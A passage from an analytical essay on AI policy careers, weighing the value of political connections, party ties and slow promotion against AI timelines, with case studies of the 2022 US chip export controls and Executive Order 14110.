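The loss depended on how powerful the departing politician was. Lobbyists lost 36% when a senator on the Finance Committee left and 31% when the senator was on Appropriations. Those who had worked for members of the House lost about 8% on average, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but they lost 35% if their old boss sat on Ways and Means, the House tax committee. Lobbyists whose former bosses sat on none of these committees had no measurable loss. Only 88 lobbyists in the sample had ties to a senator who left office, so the figures for single committees rest on few people. The main result is more secure, and it led Blanes i Vidal and colleagues to call political connections "a perishable asset".

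Former colleagues may matter as well as a former boss. *Cashing In On Connections*, McCrain's summary of his working paper, measures a lobbyist's network by counting former congressional office colleagues who still worked in Congress during the lobbyist's first year in the job. Having 128 such ties rather than 70 predicted about $155,000 more revenue a year. This is a weaker design, because people with more of these ties may differ in other ways, but the result fits the idea that a network of ordinary staff has value apart from any one powerful patron.

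Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, compared the roles of contacts and expertise in lobbying, using records on about 37,000 lobbyists from 1999 to 2008. They counted a lobbyist as connected to a politician if he had given money to the politician's campaign, and as a specialist if he worked on a narrow range of issues. When a politician moved to a new committee, connected lobbyists tended to start work on that committee's issues. Depending on the comparison, the overlap between their new issues and the politician's was 17% to 77% greater than for unconnected lobbyists. Only lobbyists of the politician's own party followed the politician, and non-specialists did so more than specialists. A lobbyist who moved from health to defence because his senator did was evidently selling his connection to the senator more than his knowledge of defence.

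Bertrand and colleagues then examined fees in some 190,000 reports from outside lobbying firms. Clients paid 8% to 10% more when someone on the team had a relevant connection and 3% to 5% more when someone was a relevant specialist. When they estimated each experienced lobbyist's own contribution to fees, the specialist premium disappeared, but most of the connection premium remained. Expertise did help lobbyists reach politicians from the other party. Among lobbyists connected to a given politician, about 26% of specialists belonged to the other party, compared with about 17% of non-specialists.

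They also found that when Congress became busier with an issue, lobbyists who specialized in it earned no more than before. Instead, non-specialists started lobbying on it. Fees are not the same as influence, and the pattern may not have held for AI, which had far fewer specialists in 2022 than health or tax. Still, it suggests that a surge of attention may not raise the value of having specialized in AI early, since people with the right contacts and a few weeks' reading will compete with people who have studied the subject for years.

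### From lobbyists to officials

These studies measure what clients are willing to pay for. None of them shows that the lobbyist then changed a law, and Blanes i Vidal and colleagues say they have no direct evidence of what clients got in return. They also expect that people who leave agencies rather than Congress may rely less on connections and more on expertise. Government officials differ even more from the lobbyists studied, because they don't need to buy access to meetings their jobs require them to attend.

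*Lobbyists into Government* (Egerod and McCrain, 2023) studies movement in the other direction, from lobbying into government. It identifies 815 lobbyists who took government jobs between 2001 and 2020, 610 of them in Congress and 205 in agencies. The firms they left earned about 36% more, roughly $320,000 a year, than similar firms that had not placed anyone in government. A contact in Congress raised revenue by around 40% and one in an agency by around 20%, so clients evidently valued knowing agency officials too. The extra money came from existing clients, who may have been paying for information as much as for favours.

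For an official, the most likely benefit of contacts is learning where a decision is really being made and hearing about it early. *FAQs and General Advice on AI Policy Careers* (Brundage, 2024) gives this as a reason to work on the inside, where it is easier to see a window coming. Brundage thinks papers on AI policy often fail because they arrive too early to help with any particular decision or just after one has been made. Someone who knows the staff on both sides of a negotiation can also ask which wording each side could accept before anyone commits to a position in public.

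A contact loses value when the other person leaves a post that matters. This is the finding about lobbyists that carries over best, and it is equally true for civil servants. Strickland (2023), in *The contingent value of connections*, found the same pattern outside Washington. He compared former state legislators who became lobbyists with other lobbyists at five points between about 1949 and 2009. The former legislators had more clients, and their advantage grew in most states, but more slowly where turnover among sitting legislators was high.

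Suppose each of an official's useful contacts has a 20% chance of leaving their post in any year. About a third would still be in place after five years, and about a tenth after ten (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11). This is a problem for anyone who builds a network a decade before needing it, but the calculation overstates the loss because some of the people who leave get better jobs. A junior staffer the official met at 25 may run a committee at 40. The lobbyists studied by Blanes i Vidal and colleagues mostly lost contacts to retirement, defeat or death, so their results provide little evidence about contacts who are on the way up. Someone early in a career may benefit more from knowing able people of her own age than from knowing one powerful senator.

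### Why officials consult people they already know

A contact can get someone a hearing, but the listener usually has no time to check what she says before deciding whether to act on it. So 80,000 Hours advises people entering government to be likeable and trustworthy as well as knowledgeable. If an office wants comments on a draft rule by Thursday, the official in charge will probably send it to the few people who will read it by then, keep it confidential and admit what they don't know. People earn that trust by briefing clearly and following up reliably, usually on matters much smaller than AI.

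Most of the direct research on how policymakers choose experts comes from health. In *Identifying Trustworthy Experts*, Haynes, Derrick and colleagues (2012) interviewed 26 Australian civil servants, ministers and ministerial advisers about how they find researchers to consult. The interviewees looked for integrity and competence, by which they meant not only an excellent academic reputation but also pragmatism, an understanding of how government works, and an ability to communicate and collaborate.

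The same interviews suggest that officials don't turn only to people they know. *Ensuring that research makes a difference* (Center for Health Journalism, 2012), the team's own summary, reports that three-quarters of the politicians and political staffers relied on media profile and prominent academic credentials to identify trustworthy researchers. One of them had "absolutely no idea" how to find an expert who wasn't already prominent in the media. The sample is small and Australian, but it suggests that a professor at a good university who has often been interviewed on television may reach a minister sooner than a careful official three levels down, even if the professor and the minister have never met.

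*Knowledge, Expertise and Science Advice During COVID-19* identifies both routes, personal recommendation and media presence, but it relies partly on the Australian interviews, so it isn't independent confirmation. It also argues that governments that draw advisers from established networks tend to hear a narrow range of views, because people find it easier to recognize and trust those who resemble them. This applies to effective altruists too. Members of a small community can easily vouch for one another, but their recommendations mean little to an official who doesn't know the community, and less to one who knows and distrusts it. Some critics later suspected a whole network of people who shared a funder.

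Broader reviews support the value of relationships without measuring it. Oliver, Innvar and colleagues (2014), in *A systematic review of barriers to and facilitators of the use of evidence by policymakers*, searched for studies published between 2000 and 2012. *Reducing the global burden of Preterm Birth through knowledge transfer and exchange* reports that the review found 145 studies, of which 63 named good access to research as something that helps, more than the 49 that named strong collaboration between researchers and policymakers. These counts show how often a factor was mentioned, not how much difference it makes.

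One drawback of working in government is that outsiders can't see the trust it builds. Brundage observes that people in government and industry find it harder to publish, since readers may take their papers for the official position, while academics and people in civil society find it easier to seem impartial. A career official may have her director's full confidence but no public record. If a decision moves to another department, or to a senator who looks for experts in the newspapers, nobody there has a reason to call her.

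Trust can also be lost quickly. An official who leaks a draft, or is found to have overstated a risk, may not be sent the next draft. 80,000 Hours warns of a similar danger for the field as a whole if people tie AI safety to one ideological camp, which makes it easier for opponents to dismiss.

### Party

Party affiliation affects rank, contacts and trust. Jobs in Congress are nearly always partisan, and presidents rarely appoint people from the other side. 80,000 Hours says that a past association with one party, even a donation, can effectively lock a person into it for many roles. Campaigns have to disclose the names of people who give a federal candidate more than $200 in an election cycle, so a donation made at 24 may still turn up in a search when the donor is 40. Serving as an appointee in one administration makes it harder to work for the next one if the other party wins. Bertrand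 and colleagues found a similar pattern in lobbying, where lobbyists with ties to a party earned more while it held power.

Someone preparing for a window with no known date therefore faces a difficult choice. The posts with the most authority require allegiance to a party, and if each party is equally likely to hold the White House when the window opens, a person committed to one has at best an even chance of being eligible for an appointment. A career official can work under both parties, but with less authority. 80,000 Hours suggests putting off the choice by working as an apolitical civil servant and declaring an allegiance only when a senior appointment is on offer. This keeps both options open, but it may leave the person without the campaign work and party friendships that often lead to such offers.

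Staff in the minority party keep working on bills and may be in the majority after the next election. Many people spend the years when their party is out of power at think tanks or at contractors such as RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the government. There they keep their expertise current and stay in touch with many of their contacts. But they have no authority to make government decisions, so if a policy window opens and closes during those years, at best they can advise someone who does.

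### Expertise that dates, and the other work

Brundage wrote some of the 2017 advice, but in a 2024 post he calls his old document on AI policy careers "basically obsolete". OpenAI didn't exist when he started out, Anthropic was only a few years old when he wrote the post, and government had very few AI policy jobs until shortly before then. He concludes that planning for one specific job is impractical, because it is unlikely to be vacant when someone needs it, and unwise, because they may miss better ones. He recommends building general skills and a body of written work instead. His argument counts against choosing a specific office years ahead and waiting there.

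He also insists on keeping up with the technology by using it directly. Knowledge of what AI systems can do may be badly out of date within a year, whereas knowledge of how an agency writes a rule lasts for decades because the procedure hardly changes. An official who learned the subject thoroughly in 2019 and then moved to other work would have returned in 2023 understanding the bureaucracy but wrong about the technology she was meant to regulate. Colleagues might still have treated her as the AI expert, which is worse than having no expert, because nobody would have thought to check her claims.

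But people who rise in government spend most of their time on matters other than AI. 80,000 Hours counts this as an argument against the path, since senior decision-makers have to know a range of subjects and people seeking promotion must therefore work on many that have nothing to do with AI. It also notes that some of the skills they learn are of little use elsewhere. It adds that the work is still useful because it teaches people how to write policy, read a political situation and get a large bureaucracy to act. That is persuasive for committee staff and senior executives, whose job is largely to do those things, but less so for someone who was supposed to contribute an understanding of AI. She has to earn her colleagues' trust and keep her knowledge current in the same working week, and her employer decides how she spends most of it.

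Starting at an AI company, as 80,000 Hours' older article recommended, would ease this conflict, since she would see new systems before almost anyone in government. But Brundage, who was working at OpenAI when he gave his advice, points out that people from industry seldom seem neutral, even though they may seem informed.

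## When preparing for later beats acting now

An official who spends ten years earning rank and trust gives up ten years in which she could have worked on AI directly, by doing research, drafting proposals or arguing for them in public. Whether that is a good trade depends on when a policy window opens, how fast she rises and what she can achieve when it does. A simple model shows how much each of these matters. The expected value of positioning, V, is a sum over the years t of her career, from 1 to T:

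V = Σ h(t) × r(t) × u × d × B

- h(t) is the chance that a window opens in year t.
- r(t) is the chance that she holds a relevant post by then.
- u is the chance that she uses the window well, which requires trust, a proposal and a willingness to press it.
- d is the share of the result that lasts.
- B is the benefit of a result that lasts completely, compared with what would have happened without her.

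If a year of direct work is worth w, then T years are worth w × T, and positioning is the better choice when V is larger than that. The model exaggerates the contrast, because officials do some good while they wait and direct work also builds a reputation.

### How many people reach senior posts

80,000 Hours published rough figures that bear on r(t). Under what it called a very simplistic model, in which only federal employees in Washington are promoted to the SES, the average employee spends 6% of their career in the SES. Most never enter it, while a few stay for much of their working lives. Nobody spends a whole career there, so the chance of ever entering must be higher than 6% in this model.

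The 6% is hard to reconcile with the article's own counts of about 7,000 SES posts and 370,000 federal employees in Washington, which give just under 2%. The lower figure matters less than it seems to. Over a 40-year career, it implies an average of about nine months in the SES per employee. If people who enter the SES stay for eight years on average, roughly one employee in ten must enter at some point. The eight years is a guess, but the result happens to match the 10% that 80,000 Hours uses elsewhere as a typical entrant's chance of reaching a senior role.

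80,000 Hours wanted at least 20 senior people who understood advanced AI, because it expected at least that many senior offices to be involved in the decisions. If each entrant has a 10% chance of becoming senior, that requires about 200 entrants. 80,000 Hours warns that this target ignores what the 200 could have done instead, and that each extra expert adds less than the one before. It also counts any senior role as relevant, although it acknowledges in a footnote that very few of the roughly 4,000 political appointments involve AI. The 20 are people who ever become senior, so fewer than 20 may hold senior posts when a policy window opens.

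Suppose, for illustration, that all 200 joined in 2019, when the article came out, that each person's 10% chance builds up evenly over 15 years, and that nobody leaves after promotion. 80,000 Hours doesn't make these assumptions. Then r(t) = 0.10 × t/15. In 2023, r is 2.7% and about 5 of the 200 are senior. The number reaches about 15 in 2030 and 20 in 2034. So even if 200 people had followed the advice as soon as 80,000 Hours published it, only about a quarter of the senior people it wanted would have been in place when attention to AI surged.

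Five is probably too high, since few people reach the top tier of the civil service within four years. If nobody becomes senior in the first seven years and the 10% do so gradually over the next eight, the number of senior people is zero in 2023 but still 20 in 2034.

| How the 10% chance builds up | 2023 | 2026 | 2030 | 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over 8 years | 10 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| Evenly over 15 years | 5 | 9 | 15 | 20 |
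| Evenly over 25 years | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Not at all for 7 years, then evenly over 8 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

If only a quarter of these senior posts are relevant to AI, the 15-year assumption gives an expected 1.3 people in a relevant post in 2023, and about a one-in-four chance that there is nobody in one.

The evidence on promotion speed is mixed. People who knew government careers told 80,000 Hours that ambitious entrants would rise much faster than usual, but it also heard that promotion generally takes longer than in other sectors because government is often less meritocratic. The officials it interviewed recommended finding somebody who is rising fast in the relevant field, winning their trust and becoming indispensable to them. They thought this could lead to a large impact sooner than almost any other route. However, this approach also ties r(t) to one patron's career, the same risk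 that lobbyists ran when they depended on one senator.

### How early the window can come

This comparison of positioning with direct work covers 15 years and assumes that u is 0.3, d is 0.5 and an average of 0.75 windows open over the period. The windows could open only in the first five years (a 15% chance each year), at a steady rate throughout (5% a year) or only in the last five years (15% a year). For each case, the table gives the value of B, in years of direct work, at which positioning breaks even.

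| How the 10% chance builds up | Windows in years 1–5 | Spread evenly | Windows in years 11–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over 8 years | 3,600 | 1,700 | 1,300 |
| Evenly over 15 years | 6,700 | 2,500 | 1,500 |
| Not at all for 7 years, then evenly over 8 | never | 4,400 | 1,800 |

For the middle cell, the 15 values of r(t) add up to 0.8. Multiplying by 0.05 for h, 0.3 for u and 0.5 for d gives V = 0.006 × B. Fifteen years of direct work are worth 15w, so B has to be 2,500w for V to equal that.

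When windows come late, promotion speed hardly matters, because everyone who is going to be promoted already has been. When they come early, promotion speed determines whether preparing beats acting now, and with a slow start no benefit from preparing is large enough to make it the better choice. Someone entering in 2019 could not know which case applied to her. Muehlhauser guessed that AI crunch time would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060, which was years 6 to 41 of her career.

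Changing any other quantity scales every cell by the same proportion. If a new administration cancels so much that d falls from 0.5 to 0.25, all the figures double. B matters most in deciding whether to position oneself at all. A benefit worth 2,500 years of direct work equals the output of a field of 100 people over 25 years. People who think one decision could prevent a catastrophe would find that plausible, but those who expect AI policy to resemble ordinary regulation would find it absurd. B is also the hardest quantity to estimate because it depends on who would otherwise have held the post. 80,000 Hours admits it doesn't know how much concern for the long term would improve a person's decisions over those of a typical talented official.

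### What a year of work is worth, and when

The model gives every year of direct work the same value. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that the value changes greatly with time. One reason is what he called nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing distant problems clearly. A decade of work on a particular safety technique may address the wrong risk, or mainstream researchers might have done it anyway. Ord thought specific research done in 2014 could easily have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, while changing a field's direction or recruiting people could have ten times the value if done early. He named political influence as one of the flexible resources worth building early, because its holder can apply it to whatever turns out to matter.

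If early direct work is worth a tenth of later work, the break-even figures fall by up to a factor of ten and the case for positioning is much stronger. But Ord was writing about a problem he expected to be decades away. He cited a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading researchers, and concluded that most of the risk was still 25 to 35 years away. He also counted only lasting gains that need little upkeep as self-improvement. Political influence only partly meets that standard, since contacts leave their posts and knowledge of AI goes out of date. A commenter added that a movement may disband or its members lose interest before it uses what it has built up, and that people learn things from trying to solve a problem that they don't learn from planning.

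Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician at the Future of Humanity Institute, saw a reason to act early that Ord had not covered. If AI comes soon, few people will have had time to work on it, so each extra year of work counts for more. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), he compared scenarios in which AI arrives within 20 years with those in which it arrives in the following five decades. He assumed that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises with the logarithm of the total effort, so doubling that effort halves the value of an extra unit of work. He then asked colleagues to compare the early scenarios with the later ones. Their median estimates were that the early scenarios were 0.22 times as likely, that current work was 1.5 times as relevant to them, and that they would receive a tenth as much total effort. Multiplying 0.22 by 1.5 and by 10 gives 3.3,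 so by these estimates work aimed at an early arrival was about three times as valuable.

That calculation assumed that work done today doesn't attract more people later. When Cotton-Barratt assumed that it does, and that effort keeps growing exponentially, the later scenarios came out ahead by about 1.5 to 1. He expected the truth to lie between the two models. The estimates came from only five to eight people per question and varied widely. The most extreme combinations of answers give results from about 0.1 to about 150 in the first model, and Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that switching from one colleague's figures to another's could reverse the conclusion. *Giving now vs. later for existential risk* (Dickens, 2020) similarly found that simple models of donations didn't strongly favour either giving now or waiting.

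Forecasts had shortened by the time Ord returned to the subject in *Broad Timelines* (2026). He defined transformative AI as systems that could take over the world if misaligned and that double the rate of scientific progress. His median date for it was 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years away. He argued that people should plan for the whole range, and he listed advancing in a government career among the activities that bring benefits only after some years. His example was a book, which takes about five years to have an effect. He put the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so a book kept 80% of the value it would otherwise have had.

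The 20% discount suits a book better than a government career. On Ord's median forecast, a promotion in 2038 has a 50% chance of coming too late. On the forecast he quotes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, there is a 63% chance that transformative AI arrives before January 2033, when someone who joined the government in 2026 would have about six years' service. A policy window might open well before the technology arrives, which would be worse still for people who advance slowly. Ord roughly guessed that if a person's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines. In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, he agreed that work aimed at an early arrival is more concrete and more neglected, but still favoured a balanced portfolio.

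*Timelines to what* quantifies the neglect argument. Its example is a master's degree that makes someone 40% more effective in every later year, which can still be the worse choice if the years spent studying count most. The post starts from weights by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt for how much each period should count. It then triples the weight of the years before 2029 and cuts the weight of those after 2036 to a third, on the grounds that a person's work has more effect when fewer people are doing it. After rescaling, the years before 2029 have 44% of the weight and those after 2036 have 13%. Undoing the multipliers shows that Greenblatt's weights for those periods were about 15% and 40%, so the emphasis on early years comes mostly from the multipliers. The post says the multipliers may be totally wrong, since they come from an internal survey that asked a slightly different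 question.

A person who joined the government in 2026, and whose chance of a senior post builds up to 10% over 15 years, has about a 6% chance of being senior at the time that matters with Greenblatt's weights. With the multipliers, her chance is about 4%. That loss matters, but it is smaller than the loss from a slow start to promotion, which would leave her with no chance before 2033. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, warns against treating the multipliers as decisive. It separates how likely each date is from how much a person could achieve if that date were right, and argues that the usual case for concentrating on early scenarios leaves out major considerations on the other side.

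### Becoming an expert in a year

By August 2026, some people in AI policy were advising others to stop planning long careers. They expected a handful of short windows, mostly within one to four years, to account for most of what anyone could achieve. Since nobody could predict those windows, they advised staying near the places where windows open, keeping plans flexible and avoiding anything like a six-year doctorate. They said that new windows were opening as often as once a month, and that they had watched many people go from knowing very little to being leading experts in a niche, and contributing significantly to policy, within 12 months.

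The claim about experts is believable because, as its supporters said, many AI policy questions are so new that nobody has a head start of more than a couple of years, and a determined reader can get through nearly everything written on a narrow one in a few months. Lobbying offers some support too, since specialist lobbyists earned nothing extra when Congress became busy with their issue. But the examples are success stories, and one can't estimate the probability of success from them without knowing how many people spent the same 12 months and failed.

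A year of reading gives a person something to propose, but not the authority to approve a rule. According to 80,000 Hours, officials in Washington also rely heavily on conventional credentials because they often have to make snap judgments about strangers. But the organization has heard of people with a science background who took charge of important issues far outside their field because everyone else in the office assumed they knew the most.

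Suppose that a year's study gives someone a 20% chance of being the outside expert whom officials consult in a given window, and that such an adviser has a fifth of the effect of a senior official. That is equivalent to a 4% chance of holding the senior post. On the 15-year assumption, a career official's chance of holding that post passes 4% after six years, so the quick expert has the greater expected effect only in windows that open before then. The 20% and the one-fifth are both guesses, and the adviser's chance will fall as more people read the same papers. *The US AI policy landscape* describes the impact of think tanks and advocacy groups, where many quick experts work, as "lumpy" and less predictable.

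If windows do open every month, a junior official will see dozens and lose little by missing one. Most will be minor, though, and nobody can tell beforehand which few will matter. The argument for acting quickly is therefore strongest for people who can already get a hearing and weakest for students with neither expertise nor contacts. 80,000 Hours now makes roughly this distinction in *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do about it*. It advises people with some experience to spend 20 to 200 hours reading and meeting people in the field, then apply for jobs. It suggests one to three years of preparation mainly for those at the start of their careers who can't immediately get an entry-level job or fellowship.

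### Government or a company

The model so far assumes that government makes the decision. If companies make half the decisions that matter, an official's h(t) halves and every break-even figure doubles. 80,000 Hours advised people to start at a company if they could. It expected companies to matter more in the near term and thought each senior person there had more influence because there were fewer of them. It also thought moving from a company into government would be fairly easy.

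Allan Dafoe made such a choice in 2021. He was running the Centre for the Governance of AI, which he had founded, and informally advising DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and its co-founder Shane Legg. He told 80,000 Hours that he could do more from inside the company, where he would understand the decisions its leaders faced and could advise many more of them. As in his 2020 essay, he stressed how much depends on who is present when decisions are made, but now he had chosen a particular company to join. He also wanted to strengthen decision-makers whose character he trusted. His team later ran tests for dangerous capabilities and worked on DeepMind's framework for managing extreme risks.

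An employee's praise for his employers is weak evidence about their character, but Dafoe's move illustrates how differently r(t) can behave in a company. He didn't have to work his way up, because the people he wanted to influence already knew him and could hire him. Jade Leung, who had worked closely with him at the Centre, joined OpenAI and then became chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Safety Institute, which fits 80,000 Hours' expectation that people could move from companies into government. Senior appointments are harder to plan for in the United States than in Britain, though, because of party loyalty.

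Advising a company may have less effect than working in government. Dafoe studied whether people control technological change, and concluded that new technology creates options that military and economic competition pushes everyone to take. By that reasoning, an adviser who persuades one developer to be more careful may only hand the lead to a rival. A law can bind all of a country's developers at once, so an official who waits years for a policy window may achieve more. But companies make release decisions several times a year, so an adviser who loses one argument can try again a few months later.

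## Who held positions when attention surged after November 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within months politicians took the interest in AI that the advisers had been waiting for. The AI Index, published yearly by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), counts how often legislators mention AI. Its 2024 edition found 1,247 mentions worldwide in 2022 and 2,175 in 2023. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), which counted differently, found a further rise from 1,557 in 2023 to 1,889 in 2024, across 75 countries.

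Data from the United States cover a longer period:

| Measure | Before ChatGPT | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI laws passed by US states | fewer than 10 (2020) | 49 | 131 | 150 |
| Bills on private-sector AI introduced in US states and territories | – | 86 | – | 589 |
| Americans more concerned than excited about AI | 38% (December 2022) | 52% | 51% | 50% |

The counts of laws come from Stanford HAI, and those for 2020 and 2025 are from its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The counts of bills come from *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026), an article from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. The Pew Research Center did the polling.

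Lawmaking had not peaked by early 2026, but its growth had slowed. State legislators had introduced at least 240 more bills by 1 February 2026. States passed 167% more AI laws in 2024 than in 2023, but only about 15% more in 2025 than in 2024. Public concern rose 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023, then barely changed for two years.

These series measure attention regardless of what legislators meant to do with it. Montana's Right to Compute Act, which protects the use of computing resources from unwarranted government restriction, and Utah's Mental Health Chatbot Act, which regulates a product, each add one to the total. Federal policy turned towards deregulation in 2025 while the states kept legislating, so the chance to adopt a particular measure could disappear even as the totals rose.

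Between October 2022 and December 2023, governments made four decisions of the kind the advisers had wanted people to prepare for. The table lists some of the people who took part in the first three and what they did while the advisers were writing. The fourth, on the EU's rules for general-purpose AI, mostly involved legislators and lobbyists.

| Person | Main work, 2017–2021 | Later part |
|---|---|---|
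| Jason Matheny | Directed IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, until 2018; founding director of CSET | White House, 2021–22; head of RAND from July 2022 |
| Tarun Chhabra | Brookings Institution; CSET | Led technology staff at the National Security Council (NSC) |
| Saif Khan | CSET | NSC technology staff |
| Chris McGuire | State Department; National Security Commission on AI | NSC technology staff |
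| Ben Buchanan | Georgetown University; CSET | White House from 2021; special adviser on AI by 2023 |
| Alan Estevez | Deloitte, after 36 years at the Pentagon | Ran the office that issued the chip controls |
| Ian Hogarth | AI investor; co-author of the annual *State of AI Report* | Chaired the UK taskforce |
| Ollie Ilott | British civil servant working on Brexit and COVID-19 | Directed the UK taskforce |
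| Jade Leung | Centre for the Governance of AI; OpenAI | Chief technology officer, UK AI Safety Institute |

### The chip controls of October 2022

The earliest decision came on 7 October 2022, 54 days before ChatGPT's release, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule meant to keep advanced AI chips out of China and to stop China from making its own. The rule set limits on how fast a chip could compute and how fast it could exchange data with other chips. A company needed a licence to sell China a chip that exceeded both limits, and BIS would normally refuse one. Nvidia's A100 and H100, the leading chips for training large models, exceeded both. The rule also restricted equipment for advanced chip factories, parts for supercomputers, and the help that Americans could give to such factories. Swanson (2022), in *Biden Administration Clamps Down on China's Access to Chip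 Technology*, reported that technology experts said the rule appeared to be the broadest set of export controls in a decade.

Several officials behind the rule had worked at CSET, which Open Philanthropy had funded with $55 million. CSET's founders do not seem to have begun with a plan for chips. In her 2019 interview with 80,000 Hours, Helen Toner discussed immigration as the main policy area that AI advances should affect, and thought talk of an AI arms race was premature. But CSET was involved in export controls from the beginning, because Congress had told the Commerce Department in 2018 to consider controls on emerging technologies and the department had asked for comments. CSET (2019) sent its comments in January to Matthew Borman, the career official responsible for the review.

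CSET's researchers then looked for the part of the chip industry that China could not easily replace. Khan (2019), in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, identified photolithography, the use of light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Only companies in the Netherlands and Japan sold the essential machines. Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, argued that China would find it nearly impossible to develop or maintain advanced factories if those two countries and the United States withheld their equipment. Carrick Flynn had written in 2017 that practical policy work would have to wait for research. By January 2021, CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, also by Khan, was recommending that the allies presume against granting any licence for the most advanced equipment.

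While Muehlhauser was finding little agreement on goals, this small group had a specific proposal that an official could use. This was possible because concern about China's military was enough to justify the proposal, so nobody had to settle the larger questions about advanced AI.

CSET's proposal differed from the eventual rule on whether to keep selling advanced chips to China. Khan wanted sales to continue so that China would remain dependent on imports from the United States and its allies. Flynn (2020), in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, had warned that some controls would help China replace imports and so erode the allies' advantage. The October 2022 rule withheld the chips as well as the equipment.

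In *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview for the China and technology newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, Buchanan names Chhabra, Khan, McGuire, Teddy Collins and himself as the small group that arrived at the White House in 2021 convinced that computing power was central to AI. He had been persuaded by OpenAI's GPT-3, released in May 2020, and by research on scaling laws that year, which showed that AI models improve predictably as developers use more computing power. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, "gave us a lot of rope", Buchanan says, when most of the government was occupied with COVID-19, Afghanistan and Ukraine. Sullivan told ChinaTalk separately that he depended on staff assigned to long-term issues, such as chip controls, to keep bringing those issues to him during crises.

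The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, has reconstructed the rest largely from interviews with former officials. The NSC's technology staff had a strategy paper by the summer of 2021, which a committee of cabinet-level officials approved, and an initial plan for the controls by late 2021. The Treasury objected that China would catch up anyway, and that the United States would have more leverage if Chinese companies kept using American technology. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo leaned the same way. CSET had made a similar argument about selling chips, though the Treasury was more doubtful that anything would slow China down. Chipmakers lobbied hard against the plan.

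President Biden eventually sided with the NSC, but the timing depended on events around Taiwan. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited the island in August 2022, and China responded by firing missiles over it. One official told Carnegie that this reaction "enabled us to pull the trigger". The plan had been ready for most of a year before these events, which were unrelated to AI, gave officials an opportunity to use it.

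Expertise did not prevent mistakes. Nvidia soon made versions of its chips with slower connections that it could legally sell to China, and BIS took a year to close the gap by judging chips on total performance and performance density. Buchanan says he would have used those measures from the start and restricted high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, much sooner. His interviewer pointed to a chart showing that exports of chipmaking equipment to China doubled after the controls took effect.

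Without this group, the United States would probably still have restricted some equipment. The Trump administration had cut Huawei off from many suppliers, and in January 2020 it began requiring licences to export AI software that analyses satellite images (Bown 2020). According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies report *AI Export Controls for National Security*, the National Security Commission on AI and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) both suggested equipment controls similar to CSET's. McGuire had been the commission's director of research.

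A 2022 ban on the chips themselves is harder to imagine without the group at the NSC. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, the speakers noted that few people outside the leading laboratories then accepted the scaling laws. Without a group at the NSC that did, the Treasury would have had the better chance of winning. Somebody would presumably have proposed a ban in 2023, when AI was widely discussed, but by then Nvidia would have had much more Chinese revenue to defend. The group therefore most plausibly made the rule stricter and brought it forward by perhaps a year.

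### The reporting rules in Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of it directed agencies to write guidance or rules on subjects such as privacy, discrimination, jobs, immigration and the government's own use of AI. The reporting rules for large models were a small part, and relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. A company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department how it protected the model from theft and what its safety tests had found. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

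Companies also had to report computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days. No publicly known model had used that many operations when Biden signed the order, so the main threshold applied to the next generation of models.

Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff, led the work. He had served in the Clinton and Obama administrations and worked on online privacy while out of government. Elizabeth Kelly, an economic adviser, handled much of the material on competition, privacy and workers, and later became the first director of the US AI Safety Institute. Unlike Reed and Kelly, Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI, had been part of the early AI governance field. The host of a CSIS event (2024) described him as leading many of the administration's AI initiatives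 from the chief of staff's office.

RAND contributed from outside the government. Matheny was its president, and Jeff Alstott, who had worked at IARPA and then in the White House, led its new centre on technology and security. In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had played a key role in the order and had advanced the reporting requirements, citing a recording of an internal RAND meeting and a researcher who knew about the drafting. Much of the criticism that followed was about RAND's funding from Open Philanthropy.

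The network had also done some of the legal groundwork. *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung et al., 2021) surveyed the tools the US government already had for influencing AI, including export controls and the Defense Production Act. Khan and Allan Dafoe were among its eight authors, and its acknowledgements list Matheny, Muehlhauser, Flynn, Toner and Brundage. The overlap shows how small the circle was, but it doesn't establish that the White House lawyers got the idea of using the Defense Production Act from the paper. The act was already familiar, and presidents had used it repeatedly during the pandemic.

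An executive order on AI would almost certainly have come without any of these people. Biden was interested, several agencies had work under way, and in July 2023 seven companies had promised the White House to test their models and share information about risks. Without them, though, reporting might well have remained voluntary, or the rules might have used a different trigger. The trigger in the order was a count of computing operations, which reflects the same conviction about computing power that Buchanan's group had brought to the chip controls. But by 2023 others, including some of the companies, also supported the idea. The order was also easy to undo, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

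### The British taskforce, summit and institute

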